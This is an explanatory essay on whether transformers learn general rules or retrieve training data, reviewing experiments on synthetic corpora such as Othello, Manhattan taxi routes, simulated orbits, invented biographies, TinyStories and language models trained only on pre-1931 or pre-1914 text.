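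The theory of local rules allows a sharper test of coverage. If Othello-GPT learns each part of the board separately, a model trained without any diagonal captures in one corner should fail to make them there, even after millions of examples in the other three. If it succeeded, it would have applied a rule learned elsewhere on the board, which purely local rules could not explain. A deflationist who would call either result pattern matching is making the unrestricted claim, which no Othello experiment can test.

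## Models trained on invented facts and simulated worlds

A model can choose legal moves nearly all the time without tracking the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four board with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, where players drop discs until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, which rarely happens before the end. A program that ignores every earlier move and picks a column at random would choose legally in more than 99 per cent of positions.

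Researchers who generate a corpus from a known rule can set harder tests, because they know the right answer in every situation, including those the corpus leaves out. They can therefore identify a model's failures as clearly as its successes. Finding out why a model failed is harder, and researchers still disagree about the causes of several of the best-known failures.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

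Two taxis that reach the same intersection by different routes can make the same journeys from there. Vafa and colleagues turned this into a test of state coherence, where the state is whatever about the past affects what can happen next. They took two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, and sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route. The pair passed only if the model gave every turn in these continuations a probability above 1 per cent after the second route. In a companion test, the routes ended at different intersections, and the model had to identify continuations that were possible from one but not the other.

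Researchers trained a language model on each of three corpora generated from a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first corpus contained the shortest routes between pairs of points, the second contained routes that would be shortest if traffic slowed some streets, and the third contained random walks. Each training example listed the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. The models never saw the map. The model trained on shortest routes had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

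| Training routes | Number of routes | Coherence score (%) | Valid routes, no detours (%) | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced (%) | Valid routes, 10% replaced (%) | Valid routes, 75% replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 31 million | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

All three models chose a legal next turn almost every time, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. To test whether the low coherence scores affected navigation, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones, forcing detours. The two models trained on shortest routes were nearly useless once a tenth of their turns were replaced.

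The researchers also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. It contained streets that ran in physically impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. To check whether random errors alone could have caused this, they added errors to routes from the real map at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

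The coherence test is very strict. If each of the 30 continuations has 30 turns and the model accepts each turn with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others, it passes with a probability of 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.41. A low score can therefore come from rare errors as well as from a bad map. When the researchers checked only the first turn after each pair of routes, the random-walk model scored 100 per cent.

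Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk model. They averaged the model's activations at each intersection and used these averages to locate a taxi on new routes. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time. They then edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model's next output was the turn that reached the destination from the new position. The model never output that turn without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

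They argue that the model has a good map but loses track of its position on it. The activation patterns for different intersections overlap, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection instead of the current one. This happens mostly on long trips, when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the positions in ordinary training routes but 5.4 per cent of those in the test used to draw the map.

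Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the coherence test. In every pair, the activations correctly encoded the shared intersection after both routes, although the model failed the test on 94 of the pairs. The errors came later, during the continuations. When they kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the coherence score rose from 52 to 69 per cent, and success on a harsh detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Many failures remained, so either the edit only partly corrects the model's tracking of position or losing track of position is only part of the problem.

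This is good evidence that the random-walk model has a usable map. The earlier control ruled out random slips as the cause of the strange streets, but not systematic confusion between intersections with similar patterns. For the two models trained on shortest routes, however, the same method reliably identified only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, so the original conclusion still holds for them.

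On the coherence test, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98 per cent, and the version trained on championship games scored zero. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the random-games version still completed 97 per cent of its games without an illegal move, compared with 5 per cent for the championship version.

### Simulated planetary orbits

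In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, which are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravitation, which explains them. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a model with 109 million parameters on them. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems outside its training data.

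The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the right answers for a sample of points. A model that already used something like force to predict orbits should need few examples, but this model's predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces. The program returned five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor that copies from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

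All five formulas describe the output of one model after one round of further training. A search of this kind returns some formula for any set of numbers, and if the numbers follow no simple law, the formula can easily change from sample to sample. The result shows that the model had no consistent law of force, which is already a serious failure, but it doesn't show that the model applied a different law to each sample.

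The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star. The model's training data therefore contained little information about one of the three quantities in Newton's formula. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the model two correct forces from each test system, so that it had to work out only the distance for the rest. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

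Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two tokens, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the released model had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

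New models were trained on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, with noise added so that small errors would not accumulate. What these models learned depended on how much of the orbit they could see. With 100 earlier positions, their activations contained an almost exact record of the ellipse's dimensions and a rougher one of the force. With only two positions, the record of the force was almost exact and the record of the ellipse's dimensions was rougher.

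A standard approximation shows why two positions favour Newton. For a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue a straight line through the last two positions, so a model that sees only those positions has to work out the acceleration to do better. A model that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and follow it round. The models with the longer history actually made more accurate predictions, so training a model to predict positions gives it little reason to prefer Newton's method to Kepler's.

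However, Liu and colleagues made the task easier than the original. Each of their orbits had one planet, and the star's mass was always the same. In the 2025 study the star's mass varied, and a model could not infer it from two positions. Liu and colleagues looked for force in the activations but did not repeat the test of whether a model could apply it to a new task. They have shown that a transformer can compute the force when the task requires it, but not that it would then use Newton's law on other tasks.

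### Invented biographies

A model may also fail to use a fact it has memorized perfectly. In *Physics of Language Models*, the first of several papers with that title discussed here, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on short biographies containing these facts and then on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models with questions about the other half. Because the people were invented, the researchers knew the models had never seen a question about anyone in the test.

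The models learned to continue the biographies almost perfectly. Whether they could answer questions depended on how the biographies were written.

| Biographies of each person in the corpus | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five, in different words but with the facts in the same order | 41 |
| Five, in the same words but with the sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6 |

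Larger models and more training did not help with single biographies. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after going through the corpus 1,350 times, so the problem was not that it had seen each fact too rarely.

Probes suggest that a model trained on one biography per person linked the employer to the whole preceding passage, including the date of birth and the university, rather than to the name alone. This may explain why it usually failed when a question gave only the name. A probe could almost never identify the employer from the activations just after the name, and succeeded only just before the text stated the employer. The model did better on dates of birth, which always came straight after the name, and answered 33 per cent of those questions correctly. When the corpus had five varied biographies of each person, the probe could identify all six facts as soon as the name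 appeared.

The retrieval claim describes the first of these models fairly well, since it could recite a biography but not use the facts in it. The model trained on varied biographies also recalled stored facts, but it could use them to answer unseen questions about the people described. Both models had practised on the same questions about other people, so familiarity with the question format cannot explain the difference.

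The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography.

### Longer arithmetic problems

Biographies test recall, because most of the facts cannot be worked out from one another. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used arithmetic problems to test reasoning. In an invented example, each classroom has 18 desks, each school has three more classrooms than a classroom has desks, and each library has two lamps. The question is how many desks a school has. The model has to ignore the lamps, find that a school has 21 classrooms, and multiply 21 by 18. To keep the numbers small, the program replaces each result with its remainder after division by 23, so the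 answer is 10, not 378.

The program that generates the problems also generates step-by-step solutions. Ye and colleagues sorted the solutions by their underlying structure, ignoring names and numbers, and kept some structures out of training. The harder set had more than 90 trillion possible structures, far too many for a model with roughly 100 million parameters to memorize. The models solved 99 per cent of new problems of lengths seen in training, and could also solve problems that needed more operations than any in training.

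Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the experiment with a program that checks every step. Their group includes Kambhampati, who has described language models as retrieval systems. They trained one model on correct solutions and others on damaged solutions, using problems with up to 15 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. A program that always answered zero would score about 15 per cent.

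| Solutions used in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from other problems | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The first row is strong evidence against the retrieval claim, since no training problem had more than 15 operations. But accuracy fell steadily as the problems got longer, as we would expect under the coverage claim if similarity is a matter of degree.

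Puduppully and colleagues focused more on whether the written steps show how a model reached its answer. On problems with 23 operations, a model trained only on valid steps still wrote invalid steps before 31.6 per cent of its correct answers. The model trained on slightly shuffled solutions was just as accurate, yet none of its solutions passed the checker. A lightly shuffled solution still contains most of the right names and numbers, so a model may be able to use it even if it fails a strict check.

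The model trained on solutions to other problems correctly answered 82 per cent of problems of the lengths seen in training, because most of those were short. It could evidently do short calculations without writing useful steps. On longer problems, its score was close to what always answering zero would get, so relevant steps do help on those.

Ye and colleagues had observed that their models almost always calculated only the quantities they needed, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues found that models trained on solutions with unnecessary steps also wrote unnecessary steps, so models' brevity comes partly from copying the style of their training solutions. To copy a brief style on a new problem, a model still has to identify which quantities it needs. But when the researchers changed only the question in a problem, the models made some calculations that the original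 question required, though they had never seen that question. They had presumably picked up clues to the original question from the way the program constructed the problem.

### Whether chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) makes a much broader sceptical claim, that chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before an answer) is a "brittle mirage" once a problem departs from the training data. The study trained models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy and varied the task, the length of the problem and the format of the prompt.

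Critics object that the models were very small. Ye and colleagues' results give this objection some support, because the number of layers in a model strongly affected how long a problem it could solve. A model with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than a model twice its size with four wide layers. A small model with few layers may therefore fail on a long problem because of its design, and its failure may be weak evidence about chain-of-thought reasoning in general.

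The word "mirage" is also too strong. A model whose performance declines outside its training data may still be using a rule, but applying it unreliably. Puduppully and colleagues' model solved 58 per cent of problems with eight more operations than any in its training. That is well short of mastery, but far more than a model would solve if its ability were limited to problems like those in its training data.

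The more defensible part of the claim is that success depends on how much a problem differs from the training data. This is a version of the coverage claim, and it also requires researchers to choose a measure of similarity in advance.

### Why some models learn the rule and others do not

Varied data helped in several of these experiments. The biographies provide the cleanest evidence, because varying only the order of the same six sentences raised accuracy from 9.7 to 70 per cent. The taxi results also suggest that variety helps, but they are harder to interpret because the random-walk corpus was larger as well as more varied, and the model trained on ordinary shortest routes was smaller than the other two. The comparison of Othello models is also hard to interpret, because their corpora differed greatly in size.

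Variety also changes what a model has to learn to predict well. A model trained only on shortest routes doesn't have to learn the streets that those routes never use, whereas one trained on random walks has to learn every legal turn. The orbit model could make excellent predictions without using force. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that models asked to output the board often got it wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged. The models had kept the information that mattered for the next prediction but lost some of the rest. A transformer trained on Othello moves still learned to identify the player with more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random parameters.

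Changing what a model is trained to predict can also change what it learns. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it does not have to keep a compact summary of its current situation. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a second task, predicting the model's own next internal state from its current state and the next token. On the random-walk taxi data, this raised the coherence score from 65 to 71 per cent and the share of valid routes with 75 per cent random detours from 85 to 95 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues compared models trained with and without the second task and found smaller gains, of three points for coherence and one for detours. In their comparison, the choice of training routes mattered far more than the choice of training task.

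These results show why a failure supports the coverage claim only for the model and task tested. The taxi model trained on random walks failed mainly in situations that were very rare in its training data, as the coverage claim predicts. But it had an accurate map and used it, so its failures are not evidence for the surface-statistics claim. Because this model learned a map, the failures of the models trained on shortest routes do not show that transformers cannot learn one.

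A single model that generalizes beyond its training data is enough to refute the claim that no transformer can, but a single failure doesn't prove that claim, because more varied data, another way of representing the data or a different training task might have helped. In several of these cases, one of those changes did help. To support the coverage claim for transformers in general, researchers would need to find a rule that transformers fail to learn under every reasonable choice of data, size and training task, and none of these studies searched for one.

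## Small models trained on synthetic stories

A program that generates biographies or arithmetic problems produces text far more uniform than ordinary English. Researchers can get closer to ordinary English, without the breadth of the web, by having a large language model write the corpus. Eldan and Li (2023) did this in *TinyStories* to find out why small models wrote so badly. GPT-2 models with about 125 million parameters could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. English itself may have been too hard for them to learn, or the variety of facts on the web may have exceeded their capacity. Training on a corpus limited to what a young child knows could distinguish the two explanations.

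### Two million stories

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, under instructions to use only words that a typical three-year-old would understand. Without further guidance, these models produce much the same story each time, even with more random sampling. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words and required each story to include a verb, a noun and an adjective chosen from them at random. They also asked for randomly chosen features, such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. One prompt specified "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending. In the resulting story, a girl decorates her room in an ancient house, and a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations.

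*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) gives the size of the corpus as 2 million stories, and Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, gives it as 480 million tokens. If the 1,500 words were divided equally among verbs, nouns and adjectives, they would form 125 million possible combinations of one verb, one noun and one adjective. The prompts for 2 million stories could have used at most 1.6 per cent of these combinations.

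Eldan and Li trained transformers with about 1 million to 80 million parameters. Each model wrote ten endings for each of about 50 story openings, and GPT-4 graded the endings out of ten.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters, 8 layers | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories, 2.5 million, 8 layers | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
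| TinyStories, 8.3 million, 8 layers | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories, 28 million, 8 layers | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| TinyStories, 21 million, 1 layer | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.36 |
| GPT-2, 125 million | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

As the models grew, they reached passable grammar before consistency, which improved most between 1 million and 2.5 million parameters. The number of layers mattered more for consistency than for grammar. The one-layer model wrote fluent sentences but lost track of the characters. In one story, Lucy was stuck at the top of a wall, but it was also Lucy who "quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy".

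Simple reasoning appeared at larger model sizes and less reliably. In a prompt where a mother is asked whether cows can fly, the three smallest models in the table had her answer yes, and the 28-million-parameter model had her answer no. In another prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, but her mother won't let her have a dog. The 8.3-million-parameter model had Lily ask her father for a dog, while the 28-million-parameter model had her ask him for a cat. But the larger model also had a boy go to school at the weekend, after a prompt in which he spends weekends with his grandmother. These examples are single completions, so they give only a rough idea of the size at which reasoning appears.

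### Whether the stories are new

A model might write well by reusing stories from its corpus. Eldan and Li distinguish copying a story, copying it with the names or places changed, and keeping only its general plot. They call the third "complex template matching." The retrieval claim covers only the first two.

To look for copying, they took 100 stories from the training data, kept roughly the first 40 per cent of each and had the models write new endings. They then measured

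overlap = (two-word sequences in the new ending that also occur in the comparison text) / (all two-word sequences in the new ending)

This is a demanding test of the retrieval claim, because the models had trained on the original endings and could have reproduced them. Most of the new endings had little in common with the originals. Even the closest match in the corpus usually overlapped little with the new ending, and in the one example printed in full, the overlap was 0.29. For comparison, copying a story and changing every fifth word would leave three in five of its two-word sequences intact, an overlap of about 0.6. Changing only the names would leave a higher overlap.

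Most four- and five-word sequences in the new endings never occurred in the corpus. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because changing every fifth word of a story alters every five-word sequence in it. The endings also differed from one another. On 50 new sets of instructions, such as words to include or a plot to follow, the 28-million-parameter model scored 8.05 out of ten for following them, compared with 9.31 for GPT-4.

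These results refute the retrieval claim for typical completions by these models, though a sample of 100 could miss occasional copying. Morris and colleagues' estimate of storage capacity is also evidence against the claim, since it implies that 28 million parameters could hold only about 100 million bits, or 0.2 bits per token of the corpus.

Borrowed plots are much harder to exclude. If an outline of a plot took 1,000 bits, the same model could store 100,000 of them if it stored nothing else. The example with an overlap of 0.29 also shows that shared wording is a poor measure of shared plot. In its opening, which comes from the corpus, Tim annoys Jen by pointing a noisy laser at her doll. In the closest match, Tom annoys Lila with a loud horn while she plays with her doll. The corpus therefore contained nearly the same situation at least twice, in different words. Eldan and Li acknowledge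 that they cannot rule out complex template matching, and suggest that the corpus may already contain essentially every plot of this kind.

Nguyen tested something closer to the surface-statistics claim by checking how often counts of short sequences in the corpus could match the top predictions of a 160-million-parameter model on 100 unseen stories. One fixed rule finds the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus and predicts the token that most often followed it. This rule matched the model's top prediction 56.7 per cent of the time. With 378 rules to choose from, some of which skipped tokens or let any word fill a gap, the figure rose to 78 per cent. But Nguyen chose the rule for each token by comparing it with the model's prediction, and calls the result a description of the model, not an explanation. An explanation would also have to specify in advance which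 rule applies, and the surface-statistics claim includes no way to do that.

### What the author model contributes

The small models learned only from the stories, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote the stories, had already learned from a vast amount of other text. When a 33-million-parameter model answers that people in France speak French, it is using information that the larger models put into the corpus. The larger models also kept characters and events mostly consistent, which people writing on the web often fail to do. The experiment therefore shows what a small model can learn from unusually orderly text, but it may be weak evidence of what the same model could learn from text written by people.

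It can also be hard to tell where an author model's habits come from. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces the stock vocabulary in stories by OLMo 3, a model with public training data, to just 3,053 stories, or 3.8 per cent of the stories in its post-training data. Outsiders can't do the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because their training data isn't public.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, had Llama 3.1 write one corpus modeled on TinyStories and another for college-educated adults, with difficult words in place of the children's vocabulary. Given openings from the adult corpus, a 33-million-parameter model trained on that corpus wrote about as coherently as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so simple language is not the reason small models did so well. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick attribute the result to synthetic text having a much smaller variety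 of short word sequences than web text. They may be right, but their synthetic and web corpora also differ in subject matter, number of errors and whether a single model wrote everything, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

The small models' coherence fell sharply on openings from a different corpus. Models trained on the adult stories did poorly on the children's stories, although the same Llama model had written both using the same kinds of plot features. This supports the coverage claim and means a high score on TinyStories openings is poor evidence of general ability to write English.

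Researchers can limit a corpus to a child's level without having a language model write it. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered web text down to what American schools teach by the end of fifth grade, at about age eleven. They kept 88 billion tokens, roughly 180 times as many as TinyStories has, and used them to train models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. The larger models did better on elementary mathematics, but all three scored at the bottom of the scale on eighth-grade problems. The coverage claim predicts this result, but a model that learns rules would probably fail too if it had never been taught algebra.

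In the TinyStories experiment, GPT-4 also graded models trained on a corpus it had helped write. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement by having large models write training answers for smaller "student" models and then judge the students' work. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were the two judges, each gave its own student a win rate that averaged 24 to 28 per cent above the mean of the two judges' rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges, there was almost no such bias. The smallest students benefited most from the bias.

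GPT-4's grades may therefore exaggerate the gap between the TinyStories models and GPT-2. They are more reliable for comparing TinyStories models of different sizes, which were all trained on the same stories. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick used a Llama model as the judge and still found that small models trained on TinyStories wrote coherently, so that result does not depend on GPT-4's grades alone.

### Labelled stories and held-out features

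Random words made the stories less repetitive, but the stories were still formulaic. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found that 59 per cent of the stories in TinyStories contain "once upon a time" and 17 per cent contain "a little girl named". The corpus also contains duplicates. Its stories have no labels for subject or style, so a researcher who wants to remove every story about pirates has to search for them.

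SimpleStories, a replacement for TinyStories, has 2 million stories in English and 2 million in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specifies a theme such as betrayal, a topic such as gardens, a writing style and a narrative feature such as a flashback. Half the prompts also ask for a grammatical feature, and a third describe an imaginary author. To vary the openings, the prompts specify the first word's initial letter and part of speech. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5 per cent of the stories.

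Each story is labelled with its prompt settings, which include one of 63 themes and one of 48 topics. If the generator drew these evenly, each pairing would have about 660 English stories. A researcher could delete every story that combines betrayal with gardens, keep the many other stories about each, and test whether a model trained on the rest can write about betrayal in a garden. This would remove about 0.03 per cent of the corpus. For a matched control, the researcher could instead delete 660 stories with a different pairing.

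The labels record what the prompt requested, which may not be what GPT-4o-mini wrote. When Finke and colleagues had a model guess the labels of 200 stories from their text, it got 49 per cent of topics right (chance would be about 2 per cent), but only 22.5 per cent of themes and 14.5 per cent of styles. Some of the errors are unsurprising, since "treasure hunts" and "hidden treasures" are separate topics. The same overlap would let excluded material stay in the training data, because pirates could easily turn up in a story labelled "island adventures". A researcher would therefore have to search the text as well as filter by label.

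Finke and colleagues trained their models without holding out any features. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used the labels to build sets of about 200,000 stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. Its purpose was to study how the variety of training stories affects the variety of a model's output, not to test a model on a topic missing from its training stories.

The original TinyStories paper contains the closest thing to a held-out-feature experiment. Eldan and Li made a version of the corpus in which instructions preceded each story. The instructions could include a list of words to use or a summary of the plot, but never both. They then gave both to a 33-million-parameter model trained on this version. In the example they print, the words are "come", "road" and "sad", and the summary describes a bus that envies a new car, has an operation to go faster and befriends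 the car. The model's story uses all three words and includes the envy and the friendship, but leaves out the operation. Eldan and Li give no success rate. The result is modest evidence that the model can combine two kinds of instruction it has only seen separately. The experiment does not test whether the model can combine unfamiliar events.

Using a language model to write the training stories gives researchers exact control over the amount of text but only approximate control over topic and vocabulary. The model writing the stories may not follow vocabulary instructions. *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (2023) reports that none of 750 stories generated by language models stayed within the vocabulary range for children aged six or younger.

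The prompt supplied "thunder" and a bad ending but didn't specify the events, and GPT-3.5 generated the roof collapse. Eldan and Li checked by hand that no story closely resembled several of their test prompts. This check is useful, but it is hard to do thoroughly for 2 million stories, so a plot that looks new may be a rewording of one in the training data. To test the coverage claim, someone would have to record what happens in each story, remove every story in which two chosen events occur together, and train a new model on the rest.

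## Models trained only on text from before a given year

A given plot can be told in many different words, so it is hard to be sure that none of two million stories contains it. Filtering by publication date is cruder but in some ways better. A corpus that ends in 1930 excludes electronic computers, nuclear reactors and the Second World War, along with the textbooks and exercises about them, without anyone having to list these topics or search for each one. It still contains indirect evidence. Someone learning to program from a 1930 library would find no code, but plenty of algebra, logic and books on ciphers.

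Language models trained only on text from before a given year are called vintage or historical language models. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompting a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 does not reliably keep later knowledge out, so researchers train these models from scratch. Models with a cutoff date are useful to economists because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crash cannot be fairly tested on whether it would have predicted the crash.

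### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as the transformers in *Filtered Corpus Training*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States.

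Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on recent web pages. Talkie did much worse than the twin on standard tests of knowledge. Many of the test questions concern things that happened or became known after 1930, and removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and arithmetic.

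Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from badly scanned text and from the different subjects that old books and web pages cover. A later benchmark, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), supports the second explanation. It has 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with nearly all the answers taken from texts of the time. A model chose correctly if it gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. Although the twin does better on modern tests, talkie did better on this one. It chose correctly on 44.0 per cent of the questions of knowledge and inference, compared with 34.1 per cent for the twin. On filling in missing sentences and phrases, the scores were 39.5 and 18.2 per cent. But when the models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text fell well behind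 commercial models.

The twin is therefore only a partial matched control. Its text differs from talkie's in date, subject matter and number of misprints, and a simple comparison of scores cannot separate the effects of these differences.

### Python for a model without computers

One test of talkie used Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models of different sizes, and a modern counterpart of each, several randomly chosen Python functions as examples and then asked for a new one. They counted the problems that each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The vintage models did far worse than their modern counterparts, whose web training text included code, but their results improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the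 prompt.

The best of these answers decodes a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that reverses it. If p is a letter's position, counting from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z", the two functions are

encode: p → (p + 5) mod 26

decode: p → (p − 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The letter "x" is at position 23. Adding 5 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 2, so "x" becomes "c". Decoding takes 5 from 2 and gets −3, which counts as 23 under this rule, and "c" turns back into "x". The model copied the encoding line and changed one character, the plus sign before the 5, to a minus.

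Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the evidence is weak. The line contains three plus or minus signs, so a program that copied it and flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time. The scoring is also generous, because a model with only a 3 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 100 attempts about 95 per cent of the time. A harder test would be a function that triples a number and then adds 5. Undoing it requires subtracting 5 and then dividing by 3, which no single change of sign produces.

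The retrieval claim, at least in its usual form, fails here because the model had no stored Python to reproduce. Instead, it lightly edited text in its prompt. The results are fully consistent with the coverage claim, since every success was close to an example in the prompt. If larger vintage models began to write programs unlike any in the prompt, that would seriously weaken the coverage claim. Performance improved slowly with model size, so the experiment is worth repeating with larger models.

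### Leaks, misprints and a modern judge

All of this depends on the corpus ending in 1930, but it contains some later text. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws, with two of the three dates wrong. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another. They also report that the 13-billion-parameter model has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

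Such leakage can happen when a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a modern book, or when an old book has a modern introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic sequences of words in each document, but these documents got past it.

Scanning errors also make old text less useful for training than its token count suggests. Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so software had to read every page from an image, and conventional software makes many mistakes with old type and crowded layouts. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on this software's output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer software built on language models reads pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts,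 which the corpus is meant to exclude. Levine and colleagues are now building their own text reader for historical documents.

Post-training can also introduce modern influences. To turn the base model into a conversation partner, the team first trained it on questions and answers made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then trained it towards the replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, preferred. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. A last round used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. This change in style is fairly harmless, but training with a judge that prefers correct answers could also teach the model facts, so the base model is safer for testing what a model can learn from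 old text.

### A check with 2,344 events

TypewriterLM followed in June 2026, with an earlier cutoff and a stricter method. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, almost 98 per cent of them from books in Harvard's library. Apart from a short list of function words such as "the", every word of an answer used in post-training had to come from a particular historical passage. A modern model wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and a version of TypewriterLM trained on those wrote most of the rest.

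To look for later knowledge, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how surprising each description was to a model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / (length of the description in bytes)

For the TypewriterLM base model, surprise averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events up to 1913 and 1.604 for later ones. At these averages, a 100-byte description of a later event is about a hundred billion times less probable under the model than one of an earlier event. Surprise also began to rise around the cutoff date in the other historical models, but not in a modern Llama model, as would be expected if the cutoffs mostly hold. However, descriptions of later events contain names that did not exist before the cutoff, such as "Nazi", and these may raise surprise as much as the events themselves.

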